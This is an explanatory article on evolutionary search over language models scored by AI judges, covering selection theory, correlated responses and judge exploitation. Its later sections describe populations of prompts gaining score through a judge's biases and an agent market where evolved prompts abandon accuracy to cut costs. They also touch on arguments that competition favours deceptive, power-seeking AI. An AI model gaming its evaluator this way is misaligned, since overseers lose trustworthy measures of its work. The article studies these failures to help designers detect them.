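# Evolving language models against AI judges: how population-based selection goes wrong

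## What it means to evolve language models against an evaluator

Evolutionary search improves a design by making many slightly different copies of it, scoring them, and making the next copies from those that score well. Engineers have used it on numerical problems since the 1970s, and in recent years researchers have applied it to language models. Each member of the population is a *variant*, which may be a version of a model, of its prompt (the standing instructions it receives) or of the program that runs it. The *evaluator* is whatever produces the scores, such as an exam with known answers, a set of rival variants or another model. A *judge* is an evaluator that is a trained model, usually a language model that grades or compares answers.

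The best-known successes, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, didn't use a language model as a judge. In both systems, a language model rewrote computer code over many generations, and a program scored every candidate automatically. They found new algorithms and mathematical constructions. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, point out that requiring automatic scoring excludes tasks whose quality is a matter of human opinion. For example, no program can measure whether a reply is tactful. They propose letting a language model do the scoring, which makes the method applicable to many more tasks, but they warn that this could produce solutions that cater to the judge's biases without being any better.

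### One generation in numbers

Suppose a company wants a better prompt for an assistant that answers customers' letters. It starts with four prompts, A to D. A judge reads the replies each prompt produces and checks them against ten requirements, such as "answers the question asked" or "gives the refund deadline". The share of requirements met is the prompt's *fitness*, the number used to rank variants for selection. A scores 0.4, B 0.7, C 0.5 and D 0.6, for an average of 0.55.

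The top half, B and D, become parents, and A and C drop out. B also passes into the next generation unchanged, a precaution called elitism, so that the best prompt so far isn't lost if the new copies are all worse. A language model fills the three free places by rewording B twice and D once. The judge then gives B 0.7 again, its two copies 0.8 and 0.5, and D's copy 0.6. Although one copy is worse than its parent, the average has risen to 0.65 and the best score to 0.8, without anyone needing to know why the better copy of B is an improvement.

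Zhao and colleagues used these rules for three rounds with a population of four, though their variants were pieces of software and text instead of prompts. On a software-development benchmark, their system met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for the strongest rival.

### What can vary, and what selection needs to know

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) represents an AI agent as a pair, (θ, Σ). θ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Σ is the scaffold around the model, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Evolution can change either part. For example, the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own source code and keeps an archive of all the versions it has produced.

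For weights the procedure looks a little different from the letter-answering example. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, make 30 copies of a model in each round and add random noise εₙ to all the weights of copy n. They score each copy's answers and convert the scores to Zₙ, the number of standard deviations by which copy n lies above or below the average. Then they move the original weights a small step towards the noise that did well:

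θ_new = θ_old + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ

where N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step. No copy survives as such; the population exists only to show which direction is uphill. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, this raised the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model from 10.0% to 60.5%. The best of the reinforcement-learning runs on the same model reached 32.5%. Another way to vary weights is to blend those of existing models, which is known as model merging.

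Ordinary training uses backpropagation to calculate how each weight in the network contributed to the error, then adjusts every weight accordingly. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward score, as evolution does, but it still sends gradients back through the model. Evolution strategies need only generated text, a scalar reward and a perturbation of the weights, according to *DART-ES* (2026). Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe this as "black box" optimisation, in which the search can measure how well a candidate performs but has no access to the function that produces the score. Evolution can therefore improve prompts and programs, which gradients can't pass through, and it can use any evaluator that returns a score.

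A second difference is that the improvement happens across a population rather than within one model. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares gradient descent within one training run to the development of a single organism, and reserves the word "selection" for what happens between whole trained models. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows that a population can improve even when its individual variants know very little. The experiment used populations of twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. Every round, each agent answered an arithmetic problem, earned 100 units of currency, and paid a fine of 500 if the answer was wrong. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy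 of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and were never told how payment worked, yet average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds.

Selection may not explain all of that rise. In a control condition, the experimenters removed agents at random and copied random survivors, and accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That change was not statistically significant with ten runs, but the model that rewords the prompts may tend to improve them whatever the market rewards. The gap between 94% and 67% is therefore the safer measure of selection's effect.

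Evolution does not always rely on random changes. Zhao and colleagues make the search faster by passing the judge's written criticisms to the model that produces the next variants. But a mistaken judge then does damage twice, first by suggesting the wrong change and then by rewarding it.

### Fitness and true quality

*True quality* is what the designers want from a variant, and fitness is the number used to estimate it. Suppose one of the ten requirements is "cites the relevant clause of the contract", and the judge marks it as met whenever a clause number appears. If the copy of B that scored 0.8 has a new prompt telling the model to mention a clause in every letter, its extra tenth of a point doesn't reflect any benefit to the customer, and citing the wrong clause makes the letter worse. Selection uses only the 0.8, so the next generation inherits the trick along with the rest of the prompt.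 *Judge exploitation* means gaining fitness through the judge's errors instead of through true quality.

The distinction is older than language models. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) uses the established terms subjective and objective fitness for much the same distinction. With language models, researchers can deliberately separate the two. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolves debating strategies in a tournament with fixed rules and changes only how the strategies are rated. One rating rewards a strategy for persuading the judge, and the other rewards a pair of strategies for helping the judge reach the correct answer.

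An experiment can detect a gap between judged and true quality only if it measures true quality separately. Teng, Cai and An (2026) did this in *JET*, where they evolved programs that steer a language model through a simulated online shop. The judge was also a program, which they developed on clothing purchases with known rewards and then froze. They used only this judge to guide the evolution of programs for buying other goods, and checked the withheld true rewards afterwards. When the search started from an unevolved program, the average true reward reached 0.78 with this judge and 0.70 with a judge that followed a fixed scoring guide. On shopping tasks not used in the search, the averages were 0.79 and 0.70. Because they had the true rewards, they could tell that the better judge had produced better programs. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, report average scores from the judge itself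 on one of their four benchmarks, a test of reasoning and planning called BigGen. A rise in those scores could reflect either real improvement or a population that has learned to produce what the judge scores highly.

### Keeping the best of each type: MAP-Elites

Keeping the top half also makes the population less varied, as the letter-answering example shows. The parents of the third generation will be B and its better copy, so D's line ends and every later prompt descends from B. If B's approach doesn't lead to good prompts, the search has already discarded the alternatives. Even with random replacement, an average of 6.7 of the twenty founding lines were left after 25 rounds in the control runs of Pilgrim and colleagues, compared with 5.1 in the market that rewarded accuracy.

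*Quality-diversity search* keeps the best variant of each behavioural type instead of one overall best. Its basic algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune set out in 2015. The user first picks a few measurable features, the *behaviour descriptor*, and divides their range into cells. For the letter-answering prompts the features might be the length of the replies and their formality, with cells for short and formal, short and casual, and so on. After a batch of random variants has filled some of the cells, the algorithm repeats five steps:

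1. Sample: pick at random one of the stored variants, which are known as elites.
2. Mutate: make a changed copy of it, or combine it with another elite.
3. Score: run the copy and record its fitness and its behaviour descriptor.
4. Find the cell to which that descriptor belongs.
5. Replace: store the copy there if the cell is empty or if the copy beats the cell's elite; otherwise discard it.

A short, casual prompt with a fitness of 0.5 therefore survives alongside a long, formal one with 0.8, because the two never compete. Its mutated copies may also land in other cells and outscore the prompts there. But the same evaluator still scores the prompts in every cell, so a prompt that fools it can take a cell as easily as a good one.

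### Fixed scores, comparisons and moving targets

How selection can fail depends heavily on the source of the fitness score. With a *fixed evaluator*, the same unchanging test or judge scores every variant. Ranking by score is transitive. If one prompt scores 0.8, another 0.7 and a third 0.6, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the first also beats the third. A population selected for higher scores therefore cannot truly cycle back to variants it has displaced. A language-model judge may give the same work different scores on different occasions, and this noise can let a displaced variant back in, but scoring each variant several times and averaging the results reduces the problem.

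A fixed evaluator remains open to exploitation because its errors stay the same throughout the search. Qiu and colleagues report less exploitation with evolution strategies than with reinforcement learning, and attribute the difference to rewarding many nearby models instead of a single one. A fixed evaluator can also saturate. Once every variant passes nearly every test, the scores bunch together and selection has almost no basis for choosing between variants, a state known as *loss of gradient* or disengagement. For example, when all 30 copies earn the same reward, none scores above the average, so the update rule for weights gives no direction for improvement.

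*Pairwise comparison* judges answers against each other instead of on a scale. *Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) pairs prompts at random, gives both the same task and has a language model debate the two answers before it names a winner. Fitness is an Elo rating, as used in chess. A prompt with rating rᵢ facing one with rating rⱼ has an expected score of eᵢ = 1/(1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)). After the match, its rating changes by K(sᵢ − eᵢ), where sᵢ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. If two new prompts both start at 1000 and K is 32, the winner moves to 1016 and the loser to 984.

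Such a rating may not behave like a score on a fixed scale. Suppose A beats B, then B beats C, then C beats A, with all three starting from 1000. The final ratings are 998.5 for A, 1000.7 for B and 1000.8 for C. C ranks highest although it lost to B, and the ranking reflects little more than the order of the matches. Comparisons like these are *intransitive*. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that language-model judges produce them both among models of very different strength and among near equals, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes the problem as pervasive. Intransitive comparisons make *cycling* possible, in which a population returns to types it had already replaced, though a few inconsistent verdicts do not prove that a population is cycling. If every variant is instead compared with the same unchanging opponent and its fitness is its win rate, the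 evaluator is fixed again and such cycling is no longer possible.

The third arrangement is a *changing evaluator*, in which the judge, the tests or the opponents change during the run. It goes back to *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990), which evolved sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that must sort any input. Each comparison swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order. For sixteen numbers, mathematicians had cut the best known list from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis evolved 65,536 networks at a time, scored each by the share of sample inputs it sorted correctly and bred from the better half. The best result had 65 comparisons. After a few generations, nearly all viable networks passed most of the tests, so the scores no longer separated good networks from better ones.

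Hillis therefore let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 inputs, and its fitness was the number of them that a neighbouring network failed to sort. As soon as many networks shared a weakness, tests that exposed it multiplied. The best network now had 61 comparisons, one more than the human record. The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) criticises the lack of proper measurements, and the published comparison covers only the best networks found, with no figures for how results varied between runs.

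This is *coevolution*, evolution in which a variant's fitness depends on other things that are also evolving. Prompts competing in a tournament also coevolve. Coevolution was attractive because nobody would have to write a good fitness function by hand, which takes detailed knowledge of the problem. Instead, each side in an arms race would supply the other with tests that grew harder at the right pace. In *Coevolutionary Principles*, Popovici, Bucci and colleagues (2012) present coevolution as a method for problems with no known evaluation function, and add that it is hard to tell whether an algorithm is progressing without a measure of quality. Hillis had such a measure. Running a sixteen-input network on all 65,536 strings of zeros and ones shows whether it sorts correctly, and anyone can count its comparisons, whereas no comparable check exists for whether a letter is tactful.

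O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, list what can go wrong in an arms race. Opponents can become too weak or too strong to learn from, populations can cycle, and a variant can specialise against some opponents at the expense of others or lose an ability it once had. Current systems for language models build in safeguards. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, evolve models together with the tasks that test them, and apply to both a *minimal criterion*, a pass-or-fail condition for being kept. This removes models that write gibberish and tasks that no model can solve.

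A changing evaluator can also fail together with the population it is meant to test. In *PopuLoRA* (2026), a single model that set and solved its own problems settled on easy ones and a near-perfect reward. Separate populations of "teachers", which set problems, and "students", which solved them, kept producing harder problems, and the resulting models did better on every coding and mathematics benchmark in the study. Even one teacher and one student improved on the single model, so most of the benefit seems to come from separating the two roles. Those experiments used one seven-billion-parameter base model and checked answers by running Python code. A judge that grades by opinion would make it much easier for teachers and students to fail together.

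## Selection also changes traits that nobody scored

When selection moves one trait of a population, it also moves other traits that share a cause with it. Biologists call the second change a *correlated response*. Dairy cattle are a well-measured example. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that American breeders raised the annual milk yield of Holstein cows by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. Although no breeder was aiming to reduce fertility, it fell over the same years, and by 2004 the cows needed about 30 days longer to conceive.

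A comparison at the University of Minnesota suggests that selection, rather than changes in feed or farming, caused both trends. The university kept two herds under the same management, one selected for milk and one unselected since 1964. The selected herd followed the national trend, while neither milk yield nor fertility changed in the unselected one. There has been some debate about whether fertility fell because it is linked to milk yield or because breeders neglected it. *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* covers both explanations and reports correlations close to zero between the two traits in its sample. The Minnesota herds are evidence against neglect alone, since nobody selected the unselected herd for fertility either, yet its fertility did not fall.

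### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict how far a single trait will move with a short formula:

R = h²S

The selection differential S is the trait's average among the parents minus its average in the whole population. The response R is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The heritability h² is the share of the parents' advantage that reaches their offspring. Formally, it equals V_A/V_P, where V_P is the trait's total variance and V_A is the part due to the additive effects of genes. *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character* (Rogers, 2023) shows that S also equals the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success, so the formula works even when parents differ in how much they reproduce.

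In the example of the four letter-answering prompts, the trait is their score, which averaged 0.55. B filled three of the four places in the next generation and D filled one, so the parents' average, weighted by places, was 0.675 and S was 0.125. The next generation averaged 0.65, so R was 0.10. Dividing R by S gives a heritability of 0.8. Prompts have no genes, so this only means that four fifths of the parents' advantage remained after copying.

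Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold extended the theory to several traits in 1983. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, gives their result as:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Δz̄ is the list of changes in the trait averages over one generation. β, the selection gradient, lists how steeply relative reproductive success rises with each trait when the others stay fixed. G is a table of heritable variation. Its diagonal entries, G₁₁ and G₂₂ for two traits, are the heritable variances. The remaining entry, G₁₂, is the heritable covariance, which is negative if variants that inherit more of one trait tend to inherit less of the other. Written out for two traits, the equation becomes:

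Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Suppose the company now ranks its prompts only by speed. Trait 1 is the number of letters answered per minute, and trait 2 is the percentage of replies that give the right refund deadline. Let G₁₁ be 4, G₂₂ be 25 and G₁₂ be −6, because the faster prompts tend to skip the step of looking the deadline up. Speed has a gradient β₁ of 0.5. Accuracy earns nothing, so β₂ is 0. In one generation:

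- speed changes by 4 × 0.5 + (−6) × 0 = +2 letters per minute;
- accuracy changes by (−6) × 0.5 + 25 × 0 = −3 percentage points.

If G stays the same, five generations raise speed by 10 letters per minute and lower accuracy by 15 points. The accuracy loss comes entirely through G₁₂. If the company also rewarded accuracy, a gradient β₂ of 0.12 would hold it steady, but speed would rise by only 1.28 letters per minute each generation instead of 2.

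If G₁₂ had been positive, accuracy would have improved with no extra effort. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) stresses that genetic correlations do not always hold adaptation back, and that G is sensitive to the environment. A covariance measured on one task may therefore differ on the next.

It is also hard to tell from the survivors which trait selection favoured. Holsinger describes 94 bugs that researchers picked up on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them alive. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the average bug, yet a larger thorax improved a bug's chance of survival when its other measurements were equal. Bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have large wings, which were a serious disadvantage.

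### A market that charged for tokens

In a second market, Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes, instead of fining them for wrong answers. The set-up was otherwise the same, with ten runs in each condition. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency, still earned 100 for any answer and paid one unit per token.

The two markets put similar pressure on the agents at first. To break even, an agent had to stay under 100 tokens per answer in the token market, or answer 80% of problems correctly in the accuracy market. Agents in the token market began at 309 tokens per answer, so they lost about 209 units a round on average. Agents in the accuracy market answered 37% of problems correctly and lost about 215. The neutral condition, which served as the control, had no money. The experimenters replaced two agents each round, choosing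 at random which to remove and which to copy.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lines left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although it wasn't scored there. The problems were multiplications of five-digit numbers, and the experimenters had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so the model had to do any working in its output, where it cost money. By the last rounds, prompts in the token market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to double-check calculations.

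Token use and accuracy had a correlation of r = 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral condition alone, so it comes from the underlying model and not from either market. In the equation, accuracy had a gradient of zero in the token market and fell because it covaried with token use. Pilgrim and colleagues did not estimate G, so the theory explains why accuracy fell but could not have predicted by how much.

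The token market also eliminated nearly all of the founding lines. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. This happened because new agents in the market descended only from the five most profitable agents. Turnover doesn't explain the loss, because the neutral condition replaced two agents a round, compared with 1.99 in the market, and its populations kept an average of 6.7 lines.

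This experiment was a demonstration, designed to produce a correlated response. The experimenters chose arithmetic because models were already known to calculate better when they write out their steps, and they used a pilot to adjust the population size, the number of rounds and the rewording instruction. They tested one model on one kind of problem. The results show that a correlated response can happen in a population of language-model agents, but provide little evidence of how often one would.

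### What rewording does without selection

The breeder's equation predicts that a trait won't change when S, the selection differential, is zero. This assumes that copying doesn't itself push the trait in one direction, but the model that rewords the prompts may do so. For instance, it might add advice about working carefully whether or not anyone rewards care. The neutral condition measures this effect, since any change there must come from the rewording or from chance.

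The neutral populations' rise in accuracy has a p-value of 0.039, which would usually count as significant, but correcting for the study's twelve tests raises it to 0.117.

The size of each market's effect depends heavily on whether the drift is real. Measured from the first round, the accuracy market moved accuracy by 57 points and the token market moved it by 27. Measured against the neutral populations, the two figures are reversed. If rewording does push accuracy upwards, selection in the token market also had to overcome that push. The 27 points for the accuracy market are probably an underestimate, since that market replaced only 0.74 agents a round and so gave rewording fewer chances to shift the population. Pilgrim and colleagues could not attribute the extra tokens that agents used in the accuracy market to selection, because the final figure of 443 was not significantly higher than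 the neutral 383.

Other experiments give good reason to expect this kind of drift. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) had a language model rewrite short programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. In 87% of 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures. A conventional operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, averaged about 143 from the same starting points. The wording of the instruction had a large effect, with chains averaging 140 structures when the model was asked for "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 when it was asked for "a small mutation". These programs were in a tiny artificial language, so the numbers may not carry over to prompts written in English.

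English text drifts too. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts through chains of 50 rewrites and tracked properties such as toxicity and reading difficulty. Texts that began far apart on these properties tended to become more similar, and the effect was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended. The instruction in the market experiment was very open-ended, as it let the model change a prompt's structure, constraints and framing.

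Without a neutral condition, drift is easy to mistake for selection. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a game in which one player can give up resources and another receives double the amount. The richest half survived each of ten generations, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that this design can't separate the effect of selection from a bias in how the model writes new strategies. Such a bias could produce opposite trends under the same selection rule, but so could differences in how the two models play the game.

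Even a neutral condition corrects for drift only approximately, because it measures drift among unselected prompts, and a model may reword "Silence is mandatory" in a different direction from an ordinary prompt. A stricter control would take prompts from a late round of the market and keep rewording them without selection.

### An accurate score for the wrong trait

When the token market collapsed, agents scored well while their answers became nearly worthless. The high-scoring agents really did use few tokens, and counting tokens is exact, but the score left out accuracy. The collapse therefore differs from judge exploitation, which requires a judge that makes errors, although the two look much alike.

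Pilgrim and colleagues use a different test for reward hacking, the usual name for earning a reward without doing the task behind it. They say their result does not qualify because they specified no reward function and the agents received no feedback. This is less convincing for evolutionary search. A prompt that happens to trigger a judge's error will likewise spread without any agent knowing how the judge scores, and it would be odd to deny that such a population is exploiting the judge. Whether the measurement is correct seems a better test of reward hacking.

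This test is hard to apply to a judge that rewards brevity. Suppose the company asks the judge to score replies for brevity, and the judge correctly ranks the shortest first. If the short replies leave out the refund deadline, the omission is a correlated response. Now suppose the company asks for helpfulness instead, and the judge gives the shorter of two equally helpful replies a higher mark. Prompts that shorten the replies now gain from the judge's error, which is judge exploitation. The missing deadline is still a correlated response, but it comes from selection for a trait the judge rewarded by mistake.

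The evolved prompts could be identical in both cases. The cases differ only in what the company asked the judge to measure, so designers need to write that down before the run. An instruction such as "helpful and concise" leaves the distinction unclear because it doesn't specify how much helpfulness to give up for a shorter answer.

The remedy also depends on what the judge was supposed to score. If it was helpfulness, correcting the judge's preference for short replies removes the pressure to shorten them. If it was brevity, a more precise judge won't help, and the company has to either score the deadline too or stop rewarding brevity.

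### How far the market experiment reaches

Pilgrim and colleagues connect their result to a dispute about AI systems in the wider economy. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition among companies and armed forces will favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans, with or without malicious intent. Pilgrim and colleagues see a resemblance to such traits in agents that keep their costs low while giving useless answers. The resemblance is limited, because the agents could only answer arithmetic problems and the experiment did not test for deception or power-seeking.

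In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) reply that people decide which AI systems to copy, much as breeders decide which dogs to mate, and that breeders can select for obedience. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and copying themselves without supervision would be a grave danger. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts the evolution of system prompts against human benchmarks as domestication. The market experiment was also domestication, because the experimenters set the prices and controlled all the copying. Its results are therefore not evidence about systems that reproduce on their own.

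They do bear on how much safety domestication provides. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to weed out systems with dangerous traits, but warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Developers can only weed out a trait if somebody looks for it. In the token market, no agent lost its place for a wrong answer, and accuracy fell to 10% within 25 rounds. A customer who checked the sums would have noticed quickly, so Pilgrim and colleagues think poor agents are less likely to succeed where people verify the work. They are more concerned about tasks that people can't verify or don't bother to.

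## Exploiting a judge's systematic errors

When nobody checks the work, selection has only the judge's score to go on. Every judge makes some errors, and selection favours a variant that the judge overrates just as readily as one that is better. Write a variant's score as

s = q + e

where q is its true quality and e is the judge's error, which is positive when the judge overrates the variant. Judge exploitation is a rise in s that comes from e. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a related definition that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022. By that definition a score is hackable if it ranks any variant above another that is truly better. Nearly every judge fails this test, since one misranked pair is enough, so what matters in practice is how much error selection picks up.

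### How much of a winning score is error

Assume that q and e are independent across the population, and that both follow normal distributions with an average of zero and variances σq² and σe². The variance of s is then σq² + σe². The covariance of e and s is σe², because q is unrelated to e. For normal variables, the expected value of e at a given score is that score times the covariance, divided by the variance of s:

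E[e | s] = s · σe² / (σq² + σe²)

Error's share of a high score is therefore the same as its share of the variance.

Suppose quality and error each have a variance of 1 and the judge picks the highest-scoring of 100 variants. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the score s is √2, or 1.41, so the winner's score averages 3.55. Quality and error each contribute half of that, about 1.77.

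A designer who takes the score at face value will think the winner is twice as good as it is. But an inflated score doesn't prove that the search failed. Selection still raised quality by 1.77, compared with 2.51 for selection under a perfect judge.

### Errors that offspring inherit

Part of the error e is random variation in the judge's marks, which averaging reduces and offspring don't inherit. The rest is bias, which is error caused by the judge's reaction to some property of the variant. If copying preserves that property, the judge overrates the offspring too.

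The equations for correlated traits show what happens next. Because s is a plain sum, selecting on s puts the same gradient β on quality and on error:

Δq̄ = β(G_qq + G_qe)

Δē = β(G_ee + G_qe)

G_qq and G_ee are the heritable variances of quality and error, and G_qe is their heritable covariance. Suppose β is 0.5, both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0. Quality and error then each rise by 0.5 per generation, so after ten generations the average score has risen by 10, and 5 of those points come from error. If the error were all luck, G_ee would be 0, and only quality would accumulate.

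These variances are unlikely to stay constant. Once every prompt produces letters that answer the question and give the refund deadline, the prompts differ little in quality. If G_qq falls to 0.1, quality gains 0.05 per generation while error still gains 0.5. Selection now acts mostly on the judge's mistakes, even though the judge is no worse than before. If the trick that fools the judge also harms the letters, as citing irrelevant contract clauses would, G_qe is negative. With G_qe at −0.2, error rises by 0.4 per generation and quality falls by 0.05, so the score keeps rising while the letters get worse.

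Reinforcement learning shows a similar pattern. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Leo Gao and colleagues found that the gap between the judge's score and true quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Later studies found the same with training methods that use no separate judge.

### When error has heavier tails than quality

A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution does, because the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) assume that error and quality are independent and prove what happens as the score needed for selection rises. If error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of the selected variants falls back to the average of the unselected population. If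 error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. A very high score requires an extreme value of either error or quality, and it is more likely to come from the one with the heavier tail.

A larger search can give a worse result. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge scores it perfectly except that it adds ten points for a phrase that one variant in a thousand contains. Among 100 variants, the phrase is usually absent and the winner has a quality of about 2.5. Among 10,000 variants, about ten contain the phrase, and the best of those ten wins. Its quality averages about 1.5, although the best of all 10,000 has about 3.9. Because this error cannot exceed ten points, a still larger search would eventually find good variants that also contain the phrase. If the judge's errors had a heavy tail,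 a larger search could always find a rarer and larger error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that whether optimising a measure too far is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and adds a benign case, in which the measure stops being informative but the goal still reaches its maximum.

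Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are judges trained to predict human preferences. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed. A search for strings of text with unusually high scores found only modest gains. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, although a test on random text was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues add that error and quality are probably not independent in practice, so the favourable result may not apply. Sampling from one unchanged model also reveals little about evolution, because each generation starts from the previous winners and can reach texts that the original model would almost never write.

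A score with an upper limit, such as the share of requirements met, rules out the catastrophic case, but a variant can still reach the limit by deceiving the judge.

### Which biases a population can inherit

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) names three established biases of language-model judges: position, length and preference for their own output. A judge with position bias favours an answer because of its place in the comparison, for example because it comes first. A prompt can't pass that place on to its copies, so the bias isn't heritable, and if the order is random, it helps or hurts a prompt only by chance. Length bias is heritable because a prompt that asks for thorough replies produces long ones, and its reworded copies will usually include the same request.

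A judge may prefer its own style, which is also heritable and can spread without selection. If the same model rewords the prompts and judges the replies, every new prompt is already in the style the judge favours, and some of that style may carry over into the replies. A neutral condition like the one in the market experiment would show how much of the rise in scores comes from this.

Prompts can pass on ways of exploiting stranger biases just as easily. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. An instruction to apologise fits in one line of a prompt and could easily survive when the prompt is reworded.

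In one condition of Teng and colleagues' online shop experiment, the model that wrote the candidate programs also scored them. It gave the programs it selected an average of 0.78, but their true reward was 0.61. The judge that followed a fixed scoring guide scored too low instead, giving 0.57 to programs whose true reward was 0.70. No second model scored the self-graded programs on the same scale, so the model may have inflated their scores because it was lenient in general, not because it preferred its own work.

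Some errors depend on how hard the task is. Ji and colleagues had a judge rank the reasoning behind correct and incorrect answers to 15,336 questions. On questions that the answering model almost never got right, the judge did worse than chance, because plausible wrong reasoning often beat correct reasoning. Its reliability rose steeply as the share of correct answers increased, and was halfway between chance and its best performance when about 15% were correct. The pattern persisted when every set contained two correct and six incorrect answers, so the judge wasn't simply benefiting from having more correct options. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder benchmark, the halfway point was 29% for multiple-choice questions and 37% for open ones.

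This is a problem for evolution on hard tasks. Good variants are rarest in the early generations, so selection may favour persuasive mistakes when accurate selection matters most. However, the experiment ranked single answers, while a variant's fitness is usually an average over many tasks, including easier ones on which the judge is reliable.

Deliberate attacks can add to these accidental errors. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn that agents that modify themselves can pass corrupted feedback on to later generations.

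### MADE and the question of who graded it

Zhao and colleagues argue that, despite these biases, a judge can guide evolution well if it has specific questions to answer. Their system, MADE (November 2025), first has a language model split the user's instruction into requirements that a judge can check one at a time. For example, MADE replaces "Is this chart good?" with questions such as whether it is a scatter plot and whether it has a title.

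The share of replies that satisfied every constraint in a hard set of instructions rose from 72% for a single attempt by the base model to 95% after three rounds of evolution with a population of four. On the software benchmark, MADE's first generation already met 48.5% of the requirements, so evolution accounts for only 13.4 points of its 22-point lead over the strongest rival, GPT-Pilot. The share of software tasks it solved completely fell from 3.6% to 1.8% over the same rounds, or from two of 55 tasks to one. That change is too small to mean much, but it doesn't support the idea that meeting more requirements produced more finished software.

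The judge that guided the search also graded the final outputs on two of the benchmarks. On BigGen, the average score rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5. On a chart-drawing test, where the judge compared each chart with a reference image, the average rose from 46.2 to 59.9 out of 100. Zhao and colleagues don't say who or what graded the other two benchmarks, which supplied their headline results.

If it was the same judge, some inflation is likely even in such a short run. When one survivor passes unchanged into each round, MADE scores about 13 variants. In the model with equal variances, the best of 13 random variants has an average error of 1.2 standard deviations. Three rounds are also too few to show whether an inherited bias would keep growing, whereas the token market of Pilgrim and colleagues ran for 25 rounds.

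Zhao and colleagues tested their judge for noise but not for bias. Its marks stayed consistent when they added visual noise to the charts or increased the randomness of its output. A judge that always overrated long answers would also pass both tests. There is some evidence against that bias, since the evolved replies to the hard instructions were slightly shorter than the originals, averaging 1,987 characters compared with 2,025.

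MADE probably improved the work, because many of its requirements are easy to check and the gains are large. Measuring how much would require people or an unrelated judge to grade the first and last generations without knowing which was which.

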